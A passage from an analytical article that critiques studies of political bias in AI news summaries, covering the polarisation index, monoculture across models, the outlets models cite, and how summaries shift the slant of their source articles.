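Eighteen of the 20 values are negative. The exceptions are Vicuna's for guns and healthcare. The median is also −2.83, so the most extreme value, PaLM 2's −9.49 for guns, does not account for the overall result. The researchers concluded that the models had "a systematic bias toward Democrat-aligned viewpoints".

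The accuracies behind these values are mostly low. Averaged over the four models, the classifiers told Democratic-steered summaries from default ones with 55.45% accuracy, and Republican-steered summaries from default ones with 57.99% accuracy. Random guessing would give 50%. These averages correspond to total variation distances of at least 0.11 and 0.16.

For abortion, the accuracies ranged from 52.3% to 66.83% on the Democratic side and from 53.26% to 69.21% on the Republican side. The two minimums differ by 0.96 points, exactly the size of Vicuna's index, and the two maximums differ by 2.38 points, which matches PaLM 2's index except for rounding. The lowest pair therefore very likely belongs to Vicuna and the highest to PaLM 2.

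If so, Vicuna's index near zero is weak evidence of balance. The classifier's accuracies were about 52% and 53%, so either Vicuna's summaries barely changed when it was told to take a side, or they changed in ways the classifier couldn't detect. An index based on differences that small would stay close to zero even if all of Vicuna's summaries leaned the same way.

Only the difference between the two accuracies is evidence of which side the default summaries are nearer. Vijay and colleagues take PaLM 2's high accuracies as a sign of a more pronounced ideological bias, but high accuracies show only that the steered summaries are easy to tell from the default ones, as one would expect of a model that follows instructions well.

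### How much could be chance

The paper gives no margins of error for the index, but a rough one is easy to calculate. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) estimates the distance by adding the shares of correct guesses in the two sets, A₀ and A₁, and subtracting one. The standard error of that estimate is

σ = √[A₀(1 − A₀)/m + A₁(1 − A₁)/n]

where m and n are the numbers of texts in the sets. Each issue had about 4,000 articles, so m and n are both about 4,000. If both shares are 56%, σ is about 1.1 points. Accuracy moves half as much as distance, so its standard error is about 0.55 points. For the difference between two accuracies it is about 0.8 points, if their errors are independent, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.5 points either way.

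By this standard, seven of the 20 values are too close to zero to have a clear direction: all five of Vicuna's, Mistral's for guns and PaLM 2's for immigration. The other 13 are negative.

The true margins are probably wider, because the formula above covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of test examples. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), which applies the same kind of classifier test to driving data, treats the variation between classifiers trained on different samples as a separate source of uncertainty. Dutta and colleagues ran each of their cable news tests on five different splits of the data and reported margins of 0.4 to 2.0 points.

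The consistency of the signs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the values are not independent. All four models summarised the same articles, and Vicuna was built on LLaMA. Independent coin tosses would give 18 or more negatives out of 20 about once in 5,000 tries, but that figure doesn't apply here. If something other than politics made Republican-steered summaries easier to recognise, it could make most of the values negative at once.

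To measure the uncertainty properly, a researcher would draw repeated random samples of articles, train new classifiers on each sample and see how much the index varied. The researcher could also have a model write two sets of default summaries and check that a classifier cannot tell them apart.

All the summaries of an article should stay in the same fold. Otherwise, a classifier might be trained on a default summary and tested on an almost identical Democratic-steered one, which it would probably label "default". Such errors would lower the accuracy most for whichever steered set was already closer to the default, and so exaggerate the index.

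### Unequal steering

Sampling error cannot account for most of the negative values. But a negative index also depends on how much each party's instruction changes the text, as a second invented model illustrates.

| Version | Default | Democratic-steered | Republican-steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 30 | 42 | 20 |
| Roll-call | 40 | 34 | 30 |
| Owners | 30 | 24 | 50 |

The model's default summaries include as many "owners" versions as "families" versions, so they favour neither side overall. Yet the best accuracies are again 56% and 60%, and P is again −4. The index is negative only because the Republican instruction changes the summaries more than the Democratic one does.

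A simple model makes the problem clearer. Imagine a line from left to right with a balanced summary at zero. The default summaries are at x, the Democratic-steered ones at −d and the Republican-steered ones at r. If accuracy above 50% rises in proportion to distance, then

P = (x + d) − (r − x) = 2x + d − r

P is −4 when the default is two points left of centre and the instructions are equally strong (x = −2, d = r = 8). It is also −4 when the default is in the centre but the Republican instruction is stronger (x = 0, d = 6, r = 10), so the index alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

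The evidence is unclear on which instruction is stronger. Kennedy and colleagues found that most of the newer models they tested produced right-steered summaries that were less recognisable than their left-steered ones. This suggests that Republican steering is weaker, which would make the index more positive. But a summary can change a great deal without becoming recognisably Republican. In the New Mexico example from Vijay and colleagues, the Republican-steered summary suggests that readers "consider the role of firearms", which is hardly a typical Republican argument, but its wording differs so much from the default that a classifier could easily tell the two apart.

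The steered summaries also depend on how a model portrays each party, which may be inaccurate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic scale and a social one. The models' default answers were close to the ones they gave when told to be centrist, but the questionnaire placed those default answers on the libertarian left. The questionnaire doesn't involve news, but the same problem could affect summaries. If a model caricatures Republicans when steered, even a balanced default summary will be far from its Republican one.

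One way to avoid this is to replace the steered summaries with real partisan journalism, as *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* did. It measured text similarity instead of training a classifier, which would probably have separated machine-written summaries from full news articles by style and length. For all four models, most summaries were about equally similar to both sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned further right than GPT-4o mini, but the gap was only 0.005 on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match.

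Another option is to keep the steered summaries and add a reference point. Democratic and Republican editors could revise the model's default summaries together, changing as few words as possible, until both sides accepted them as balanced. The researcher would then calculate the index for the edited and original summaries, using the same steered sets for both. Subtracting one index from the other would cancel d and r and leave 2x.

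For the second invented model, the editors might change nothing, and both indices would be −4. Suppose they balanced the first model's default summaries so that 30 were the families version, 40 the roll-call version and 30 the owners version. The accuracies would become 66% and 55%, and the index would rise from −4 to +11. That rise would show that the first model's original summaries had a Democratic lean that the second model's lacked.

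A simpler and possibly more accurate option is to have people or a model judge rate the politics of all three sets directly. In a 2026 study of television news, Dutta and colleagues found that a language model's direct ratings agreed with human judgements better than a measure of how easily each cable segment could be told from broadcast news. This was true even when they tested both methods on the same segments.

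### Articles that already lean left

The lean of the source articles can also make the index negative, because x includes both that lean and any lean the model adds. The gun-bill article already leans left, so a faithful summary needs fewer changes to become a Democratic version than a Republican one. For the Republican version, the model has to move the fine and Hale's objection to the front and leave Ruiz out.

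This assumes that each instruction pulls the summary towards a fixed partisan position. If each instruction instead shifted the summary by a fixed amount from the article's own position, the article's lean would cancel out. The first assumption seems closer to the gun-bill example, but nobody has tested which is more accurate for these models.

Balancing the outlets, as Vijay and colleagues tried to do, might not remove this problem. An article about a school shooting mentions grieving parents and a call for action whether it comes from a left-leaning or a right-leaning newspaper, and these details are easier to turn into a Democratic summary than a Republican one. This might help explain why guns have the most negative average, although the averages for the five issues are close.

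Huang and colleagues found no general Democratic lean when they balanced the mix of articles. Ten of their 13 models produced more right-leaning than left-leaning text. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the split was 65.6% right and 25.1% left. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced 54.1% left-leaning and 39.4% right-leaning text. These results don't overturn the earlier ones, because the models were different and each summary covered several articles. The classifier may also have labelled too many summaries right-leaning.

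The most direct control is to score each source article on the same scale as its summary, as Xia and colleagues did in their audit of AI browsers. To keep the index, a researcher could write pairs of articles with the same facts, one sympathetic to the families and one to the gun owners, and calculate P separately for each group.

Suppose the two articles in each pair lean equally far in opposite directions, and the two instructions are equally strong. A model that only reproduced the lean of its articles would have a negative index for the first group and a positive index of the same size for the second. A model that added a Democratic lean would have a lower index for both groups. Instructions of unequal strength would also shift both values, so this test would work best alongside the edited summaries.

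### Length and giveaway phrases

A classifier uses any feature that helps it separate two sets of texts, including features with no political meaning, such as length. The table shows how many more words the steered summaries contained, on average, than the default ones.

| Model | Democratic-steered minus default | Republican-steered minus default | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | +9.6 | +14.7 | −4.86 |
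| Mistral-7B | +4.7 | +4.8 | −2.46 |
| PaLM 2 | +10.9 | +7.0 | −3.95 |
| Vicuna-7B | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.04 |

Length could explain part of the result for LLaMA. Its default summaries averaged 155 words, and the Republican-steered summaries were further from that length than the Democratic-steered ones, so they would be easier to recognise by length. If the lengths followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 words (an invented figure), a classifier that used only length would score 54.8% on the Democratic side and 57.3% on the Republican side. That would give an index of −2.5, about half the published value.

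Length cannot explain PaLM 2's result. Its Democratic-steered summaries were further in length from the default (101 words against 90) than its Republican-steered ones (98 words), so length would push the index up. With the same assumed spread, length alone would give about +1.9 instead of the published −3.95. For Mistral, the two length gaps are almost equal, so length alone would give an index close to zero. Vicuna's lengths hardly differ, which fits its index but doesn't explain much, because its summaries barely responded to the instructions.

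Phrases copied from the instructions could have a stronger effect. The words "As a democrat newspaper", from the New Mexico example, identify a summary as Democratic-steered even if the rest is identical to the default. If the models wrote an equivalent Republican phrase more often, the Republican-steered summaries would be easier to recognise and the index would become more negative. The word "news" in the Republican list for guns may come from such a phrase.

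These explanations are fairly easy to test. A researcher could remove party names and phrases in which the model describes its own role, cut all the summaries to the same length, and retrain the classifiers. A second test, adapted from the random-sentence control used by Dutta and colleagues, would have the models write Democratic and Republican summaries of articles with no political content, such as football results. If the index for football were also about −4, an index of −4 for guns would probably reflect a general tendency to write differently for Republican readers. If the index for football were close to zero, that explanation would be much weaker.

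### What the index supports

For LLaMA, Mistral and PaLM 2, the classifiers usually distinguished Republican-steered summaries from default ones more reliably than they distinguished Democratic-steered ones. In most cases the gap is larger than sampling error would explain. The Republican versions from these models therefore probably differed more from the default than the Democratic versions did. Vicuna shows no such pattern.

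This evidence doesn't establish that the models add a pro-Democratic bias. PaLM 2's result for guns is the hardest to dismiss, because −9.49 is several times the rough margin of error and the model's average lengths would push the index in the other direction. The result could reflect a real Democratic lean in the default summaries, but it could also come from articles that gave the model more material for the Democratic side, a Republican instruction that changed the text more, or phrases that revealed which instruction the model had been given. The index can't distinguish between these explanations.

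Vijay and colleagues promised to release their articles and summaries. These would be enough to test the effects of length and giveaway phrases without generating new text. Separating the model's slant from the articles' would take more work, because someone would first have to judge the political slant of each article.

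## Monoculture: do different models frame the news alike

The polarisation index measures one model at a time, so it can't show whether a reader who distrusts one chatbot's summary would get a different one from another chatbot. If every model turned the gun-bill article into the families version, a second chatbot's summary would seem to confirm the first, and readers would have little reason to suspect a slant. The roll-call version would favour neither party, but if every model wrote it, readers who switched between chatbots would still never learn about Ruiz or the fine.

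### Monoculture and outcome homogenisation

In farming, monoculture means growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They showed that this can do harm even without a disaster.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself, making errors that are independent of the other firm's, or it can use a more accurate ranking from an outside vendor, which gives every customer the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the vendor's list, the second firm gets the vendor's second choice, even if the vendor has overrated that person. With its own ranking, the second firm might have hired someone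 better.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best to use the vendor's list, whatever the other does, even though both would make better hires on average if neither used it. The loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on it for a hiring market in which employers receive advice, and concluded that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare.

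The theorem doesn't apply directly to people who read the news, because they are not competing for a candidate. But for them too, a second opinion helps only if its errors differ from those of the first.

Chatbots from different companies use different algorithms but may have learned from much the same text. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened the definition of monoculture to include similar systems that share components such as training data. They called the harm they feared outcome homogenisation, meaning that the same people get a bad result from every system. Their main example is a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects.

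To measure it, let Fᵢ(j) be 1 if system i fails on case j and 0 if it doesn't. For k systems,

H = E[F₁(j) × F₂(j) × … × Fₖ(j)] / (E[F₁(j)] × E[F₂(j)] × … × E[Fₖ(j)])

where E is the average over all cases. The top of the fraction is the share of cases in which every system fails. The bottom is the share one would expect if each system failed at its usual rate, independently of the others. H is 1 if the failures coincide only as often as chance predicts, and higher if they fall on the same cases.

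For news, a failure could be a summary that leaves out a bill's opponents. Suppose three models each omit the opponents for 20 of 100 articles. If these omissions were independent, all three models would omit them for 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the articles. If all three omitted them for eight articles, H, the observed rate divided by the expected rate, would be 8 / 0.8 = 10. If all three omitted them for the same 20 articles, H would be 25.

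That is the highest possible value at this failure rate. If each model left out the opponents half the time, H could not exceed 4, so comparing H between groups of models with different failure rates is risky. A high H also doesn't show why the models agree. If an article mentions the opponents only in its last sentence, many human editors would leave them out too. Calculating H for several editors working on the same articles would show how much of the agreement comes from the articles.

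Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components lead to shared failures. In three fairness datasets, systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same underlying model, and depended on how the researchers had adapted it to each task. A similar origin is therefore not enough to predict that two chatbots will make the same mistakes.

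In research on news, "monoculture" can refer to at least three things. Models may share a stereotype of how each party talks, their default summaries may be alike, or they may rely on the same outlets when they search the web. None of these implies the others. For example, models that imitate the parties in the same words can still write different default summaries.

### Shared stereotypes of party language

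Vijay and colleagues looked for a shared stereotype in the steered summaries of their four models from 2023. For each model, they took the 20 words with the most extreme token bias scores on each side, then counted how many each pair of models had in common. If 8 of LLaMA's 20 Democratic words about guns were also on Mistral's list, the overlap would be 40%.

The consistency index is the average overlap. The paper gives it as

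CI = [1 / (|M| × (|M| − 1))] × Σ |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| × 100

where |M| is the number of models and |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| is the number of words on the lists of both model i and model j. Four models make 12 pairs, counting each pair in both directions. If every pair shared 8 words, this formula would give 800 instead of 40%, because it lacks a division by the length of the lists. The corrected version is

CI = [100 / (20 × |M| × (|M| − 1))] × Σ |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ|, for i ≠ j

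The published percentages are all plausible in size, so the researchers presumably did divide by 20 and only the printed formula is wrong.

The headline figures have a more serious problem. The paper's abstract reports a 55% overlap for Democratic vocabulary and 52% for Republican vocabulary, but these averages include each model's overlap with itself, which is always 100%. Four of the 16 comparisons are of this kind:

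Democratic: (4 × 100 + 12 × 40.5) / 16 = 55.4%

Republican: (4 × 100 + 12 × 36.65) / 16 = 52.5%

The overlap between different models is therefore 40.5% for Democratic words and 36.65% for Republican ones. Vijay and colleagues report these lower figures in brackets, but their conclusion uses 55.37%. With four models, comparing each model with itself would produce an index of 25% even if no two models shared a word.

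Different models shared about 8.1 of their 20 Democratic words and 7.3 of their 20 Republican words, a difference of less than one word per list.

LLaMA and Vicuna had the highest overlap on both sides, at 62% and 51%, which is unsurprising because Vicuna is based on LLaMA. Without that pair, the averages fall to 36.2% and 33.8%. The lowest overlap was 28% on both sides, each time in a pair that included Google's PaLM 2.

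### How much overlap chance would produce

Two lists of 20 words drawn at random from the same pool of V words can have some words in common. Each word on one list has a 20/V chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap is smaller when the pool is larger.

| Words eligible for the lists | Expected number in common | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 40% |
| 100 | 4 | 20% |
| 200 | 2 | 10% |
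| 1,000 | 0.4 | 2% |

An overlap of 40.5% would be strong evidence of similarity if a thousand words were eligible, but no evidence if only 50 were. The number of eligible words is unknown, but it must be much smaller than the models' full vocabulary, because the token bias score favours common words, and the most common words in summaries of gun articles will be much the same for any model. All four models also summarised the same articles, which makes shared words more likely.

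A researcher could estimate the chance overlap without knowing the pool's size. For each article and model, the researcher would randomly label one steered summary Democratic and the other Republican, then rebuild the lists and measure the overlap again. The new lists would still favour common words but would contain no real party differences. If their overlap were close to 40%, the published result would mean very little.

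The index also doesn't account for the size of the scores. Every model gets a full list of 20 words for each party, even a model like Vicuna, whose summaries seem to have changed very little when it was told to take a side.

Two models' lists could overlap far more than chance would predict because both models imitate the parties accurately. Democratic politicians talk about "gun violence" much more than Republicans do, for example, so two accurate models would both put those words on the Democratic list. A shared mistake would be better evidence of monoculture, such as several models attributing to Republicans a phrase that real Republicans rarely use. Finding one would require comparing the lists with real speeches or partisan journalism as well as with each other.

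### Classifiers trained on one model and tested on another

Vijay and colleagues also used the classifiers behind the polarisation index to check whether models were similar. They trained each classifier on one model's summaries and tested it on another's. If both models respond to a party instruction in the same way, the classifier should still work.

| Task | Tested on the same model | Tested on other models | Above-chance accuracy that carries over |
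|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic-steered or default | 55.45% | 52.98% | 55% |
| Republican-steered or default | 57.99% | 53.47% | 43% |

The last column accounts for guessing, which would be right half the time. On the Democratic side, for example, a classifier beat guessing by 5.45 points on its own model and by 2.98 points on the others, or 55% as much. The researchers called the two sets of accuracies close and took this as a sign of monoculture, but the classifiers lost about half of their already small advantage over guessing when applied to other models.

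The half that survived may have little to do with politics, because the differences in length and the copied phrases that may distort the polarisation index could also help a classifier recognise another model's steered summaries. Some of what was lost may have been expressions a model uses often rather than how it portrays either party.

The Republican-steered summaries were easier to recognise within a model, but less of that advantage carried over to other models. Perhaps the models differed more in how they imitated Republicans, which would fit the slightly lower overlap in Republican words. Four models are too few to establish this, especially as two of them are closely related.

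### How alike different models' answers are

Most readers see default summaries, but neither test compares these across models. Most research on default answers concerns creative or everyday requests rather than news.

The best-known study is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), in which 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases.

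For comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But most of those pairs were answers to different requests, and answers to the same request will be more alike. A revised version of the paper says the random pairs only give a sense of the scale.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison by pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that compared time to a river and another to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence.

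In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, so Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some effect remains. However, those pairs were repeated answers from the same model, under a setting meant to make them more varied, so the figure is better evidence that one model's answers resemble each other than that different models give similar answers.

The original study also measured agreement between models more directly. For each request, Jiang and colleagues picked the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, it would be one if each model's answers resembled only one another, and about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer. The models' answers therefore overlapped but remained partly distinct. Neither team had a usable set of human answers, so these data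 don't show whether people's answers would have been more varied.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares one-word answers, which either match or don't, so it doesn't need embeddings. The first versions covered 44 models, and the third, from October 2026, covers 105. In the third version, the models answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. When simply told to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

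This study does compare the models with people. In 20 categories that psychologists had also put to people, the most popular answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. The comparison is rough, because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only the first item on each list, but the gap is large. When the models avoided the most popular answer, they often agreed on the second choice; for example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

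Parikh also traced the source of this agreement in models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most popular one rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from examples of good replies. Later stages barely changed it. Part of that rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all. Before fine-tuning, the tested models already ranked the popular answer above its main rivals in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. The preference therefore seems to come largely from the text used in the first stage of training, and fine-tuning makes models give the popular answer more consistently.

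The models probably agree because developers train them in similar ways on similar text, which would make this monoculture in Bommasani and colleagues' sense. Related models also shared more of their unusual answers than chance would predict, much as LLaMA and Vicuna shared more of their party vocabulary. But naming a tree is very different from summarising an article, because the article determines much of what the summary says.

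### Similarity between summaries of the same article

Summaries of the same article are similar whatever their politics, because they share names, places and events. The three gun-bill summaries show how large this effect is. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. It is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use exactly the same words.

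| Versions compared | Words in common | Words in total | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families and roll-call | 20 | 65 | 0.31 |
| Owners and roll-call | 19 | 63 | 0.30 |
| Families and owners | 11 | 76 | 0.14 |

The two partisan versions are the least similar pair, as expected, but the roll-call version is almost equally similar to both. If one model wrote the roll-call version, its similarity score with a second model would be almost the same whether the second wrote the families version or the owners version. A similarity score can therefore show that two models differ, but not which one leans left.

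Very few studies seem to compare several models' default summaries of the same news articles. In a student project, *Meaning and Word Overlap in AI Summaries*, Mhaiskar (2025) had ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 each summarise 100 CNN articles in 150 words. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.255 for ChatGPT, 0.247 for Gemini and 0.259 for Grok. Mhaiskar concluded that the models converge strongly.

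The project reports one score for each model, but comparing the three models with one another should produce a score for each pair, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that Mhaiskar compared each summary with its article, as in the project's second test. The nearly equal scores therefore probably show only that the three models stayed about equally close to the articles, not that they framed the news alike.

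Summaries can get fairly similar scores when compared with the same article and still differ a great deal from each other. Compared with the gun-bill article, the families version scores 0.36, the roll-call version 0.34 and the owners version 0.29, but the families and owners versions share only 11 words, mostly words such as "the", "gun" and "senate".

The project also reports average cosine similarities of 0.59 to 0.60 as evidence that the models agree on meaning. Its published code calculates these from word counts, so they are a second measure of shared vocabulary.

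A better study could borrow Parikh's exact matching and record which fact each summary of an article opens with. For the gun bill, that might be the families' wait, the fine or the vote. If 90% of models opened with the families' wait but only 40% of human editors did, the models would be framing the story alike, and the direction would be clear. The researcher could also list each article's main facts and calculate H for cases where every model leaves out the same one.

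Huang and colleagues found opposite leans in Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which is some indirect evidence that models do not all lean the same way. Xia and colleagues found that browser summaries were less spread out between left and right than their source articles, but summaries can become more moderate without becoming alike in the facts they include.

### Which outlets the models cite

When a chatbot searches the web, its choice of sources can slant its answer. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025), Minici, Consonni and colleagues asked three models for the ten latest articles on each of 24 subjects, every day for a week in May 2025, and compared the results with Google News.

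They measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If a system links to n outlets, xᵢ is the number of links to outlet i and x̄ is the average number per outlet, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Suppose a chatbot gives 12 links to four outlets. If each outlet gets three, the Gini index, G, is 0. If one gets nine and the others get one each, the differences between outlets add up to 48, counting each pair twice, and G is 48 / (2 × 16 × 3) = 0.5. But G would also be 0 if the chatbot used only two outlets and gave each six links. The index measures how evenly a system spreads its links among the outlets it uses, so readers also need to know the number of outlets.

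| System | Outlets per subject | Gini index compared with Google News | Lean of outlets compared with Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 19.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 | No clear difference | Slightly further left |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | No clear difference | Further right |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1 | More unequal | Further right |

GPT-4o mini and Claude used significantly fewer outlets than Google News. Gemini's smaller difference could be due to chance. Only GPT-4o mini had a significantly higher Gini index, which measures how unevenly attention is spread across outlets, although the paper's summary describes all three models as more uneven.

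Models that each draw on a narrow range of outlets form a monoculture only if those ranges are similar. The results suggest that the ranges partly differed. Claude often linked to official bodies and campaign groups, such as the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union, while GPT-4o mini gave more space and higher positions to outlets that had signed deals with its maker, OpenAI. Such deals would make chatbots less alike as long as AI companies sign them with different publishers.

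A more recent study, Miyazaki and Thompson's *Inside AI's election news diet* (2026), compared five models' sources directly. It put the same question to each model about each of the 35 US Senate races on each of the 18 days before the November 2026 election, and collected more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day.

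Each model also relied most on a different news outlet: GPT on the Associated Press, Claude on Yahoo, Gemini on the public broadcaster PBS and Grok on the *New York Times*. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own sites. Claude cited little of either, and more than half of its citations were to news. Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and the candidates' positions for only 6%, whereas GPT and Gemini concentrated on positions and rarely looked up polls.

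Random variation is unlikely to explain such a low overlap. When Minici and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the same request several times, the sets of links it returned had a typical Jaccard similarity of 0.8. They tested an older model on a different task, but their result suggests that a chatbot's choice of sources can be fairly stable.

Different websites may still carry the same reporting. Yahoo republishes articles from many other outlets, so Claude could cite Yahoo and GPT the Associated Press for essentially the same story, and a count of shared websites would show no overlap. To find out whether voters got different information, a researcher would have to compare the articles or, better still, the answers.

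### A weakness that several chatbots share

Chatbots that mostly use different sources can still cite the same kind of bad source. In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, published a test in *Politico* of how chatbots handle partisan websites that look like local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site, and only one answer described a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only sources named in the text were partisan sites. The analysts wrote that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

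If each chatbot gave 24 answers, the percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a lookalike site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is large enough to take seriously, but with so few answers, the order of the chatbots between them could easily change. The analysts also built their prompts around 12 sites, six on each side, so the 48.2% doesn't apply to election questions in general. NewsGuard has a commercial interest because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

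Left-leaning lookalikes appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often during the period. If that explains the difference, the chatbots could have favoured one side without any political bias of their own. Any system that searches for recent articles about a local race would find more from the network that publishes most, so a well-funded campaign could shift several chatbots in the same direction at once.

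The formula for outcome homogenisation (H) could test how far the chatbots fail together. If each citation of a lookalike counts as a failure, and all seven chatbots received the same 24 prompts, independent failures would coincide in all seven on about one prompt in 210. If all seven cited a lookalike on even one of the 24 prompts, H would be about 9. The prompts could explain some of that, because every chatbot has few alternatives when real newspapers barely cover a race. Repeating the test on races with plenty of local reporting would show whether the chatbots still failed together when they had better sources.

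AI products differ in how they handle websites that pose as local news. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR on sites of unknown origin that targeted important races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT drew on these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

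## Change between the source article and its summary

A researcher can score each source article and its summary on the same scale, such as −1 for left, 0 for centre and 1 for right, and count the changes. Comparing models only with each other misses these changes because it leaves out the source article. One such change is attenuation, in which the summary has a weaker slant than its source, as in the roll-call version of the gun-bill article.

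Over thousands of articles, these scores can show whether the summaries are further left or right than the articles, and whether they are closer to the centre.

### An attempt to hold the slant fixed

Liu and colleagues first tested six older systems, including ChatGPT, on 500 randomly chosen articles. More than half of the summaries received a different political label than their source article did, and about a quarter shifted to the partisan extremes.

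They then built P^3SUM to keep the summary's political label the same as the article's. Most language models write one word after another, but P^3SUM is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines a whole summary over 1,000 steps. At each step, a classifier labels the draft as left, centre or right. If the label differs from the article's, the program adjusts the draft to make the article's label more likely.

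The main measure is the success rate, the share of summaries with the same stance label as their article. P^3SUM scored between 54% and 55% on three collections of news articles. The best scores from other systems on those collections were 53.5%, 48.7% and 53.2%. Telling a model to preserve the author's stance had mixed effects. The score of Meta's Llama 2 rose from 43.0% to 51.5% on one collection but fell from 42.0% to 40.2% on another.

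A success rate of 55% is low for a program guided by the same classifier that graded it. Errors by the classifier may be part of the reason. In one example, it labelled an article about the 2020 election as centrist but a rival system's summary of that article as right-leaning. The summary said that Biden had to confront the pandemic, rebuild the economy and address climate change, which few American readers would call right-leaning. Some of the changes that Liu and colleagues counted were therefore probably labelling mistakes.

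*News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) describes a later method that tries to preserve a journalist's morally charged words instead of a political label. In the gun-bill article, "law-abiding" might be one of them. Such words are more specific than a label, but a summary could keep them and still leave out one side's argument.

### The browser audit

The largest comparison of articles and summaries is the audit of AI browsers by Xia and colleagues. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets, published between January 2024 and June 2025. Ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check determined the groups:

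| Group | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Left | MSNBC, *The New York Times*, CNN, NBC News, *The Guardian* |
| Centre | Associated Press, Reuters, *The Hill*, *Forbes*, CBS News |
| Right | *Reason*, *The Free Press*, *The Wall Street Journal*, OANN, Fox News |

The researchers had also considered Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but dropped them because the browsers consistently refused to summarise their pages.

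In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Chrome, Edge and Comet and used each browser's own feature to summarise it. Google's Gemini wrote the summaries in Chrome, and Microsoft's Copilot wrote those in Edge. The researchers kept only articles that all three browsers had summarised, and removed videos, podcasts and very short texts. This left 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries.

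The model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored the slant of every article and summary from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), and the text's stance towards each party as −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or 1 (positive). The prompt's instructions were to judge the author's own framing and ignore views that the author "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes".

Two people checked the method by labelling 25 articles and their 75 summaries. They agreed with each other on slant 79% of the time, so the correct label was in dispute for about one text in five. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them about as often, 80% of the time. Most disagreements about slant were between neighbouring scores. On stance, GPT-5.2's agreement was 92% for Democrats and 82% for Republicans.

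Averaged over the three browsers, 28.3% of the 2,919 left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the 2,477 right-leaning ones had summaries with less slant. Of the 8,381 centrist articles, 94.7% had centrist summaries. Overall, about 15% of the summaries moved towards or away from the centre, whereas Liu and colleagues found label changes far more often.

| Browser | Left-leaning articles attenuated | Right-leaning articles attenuated |
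|---|---|---|
| Edge | 34% | 53% |
| Chrome | 30% | 28% |
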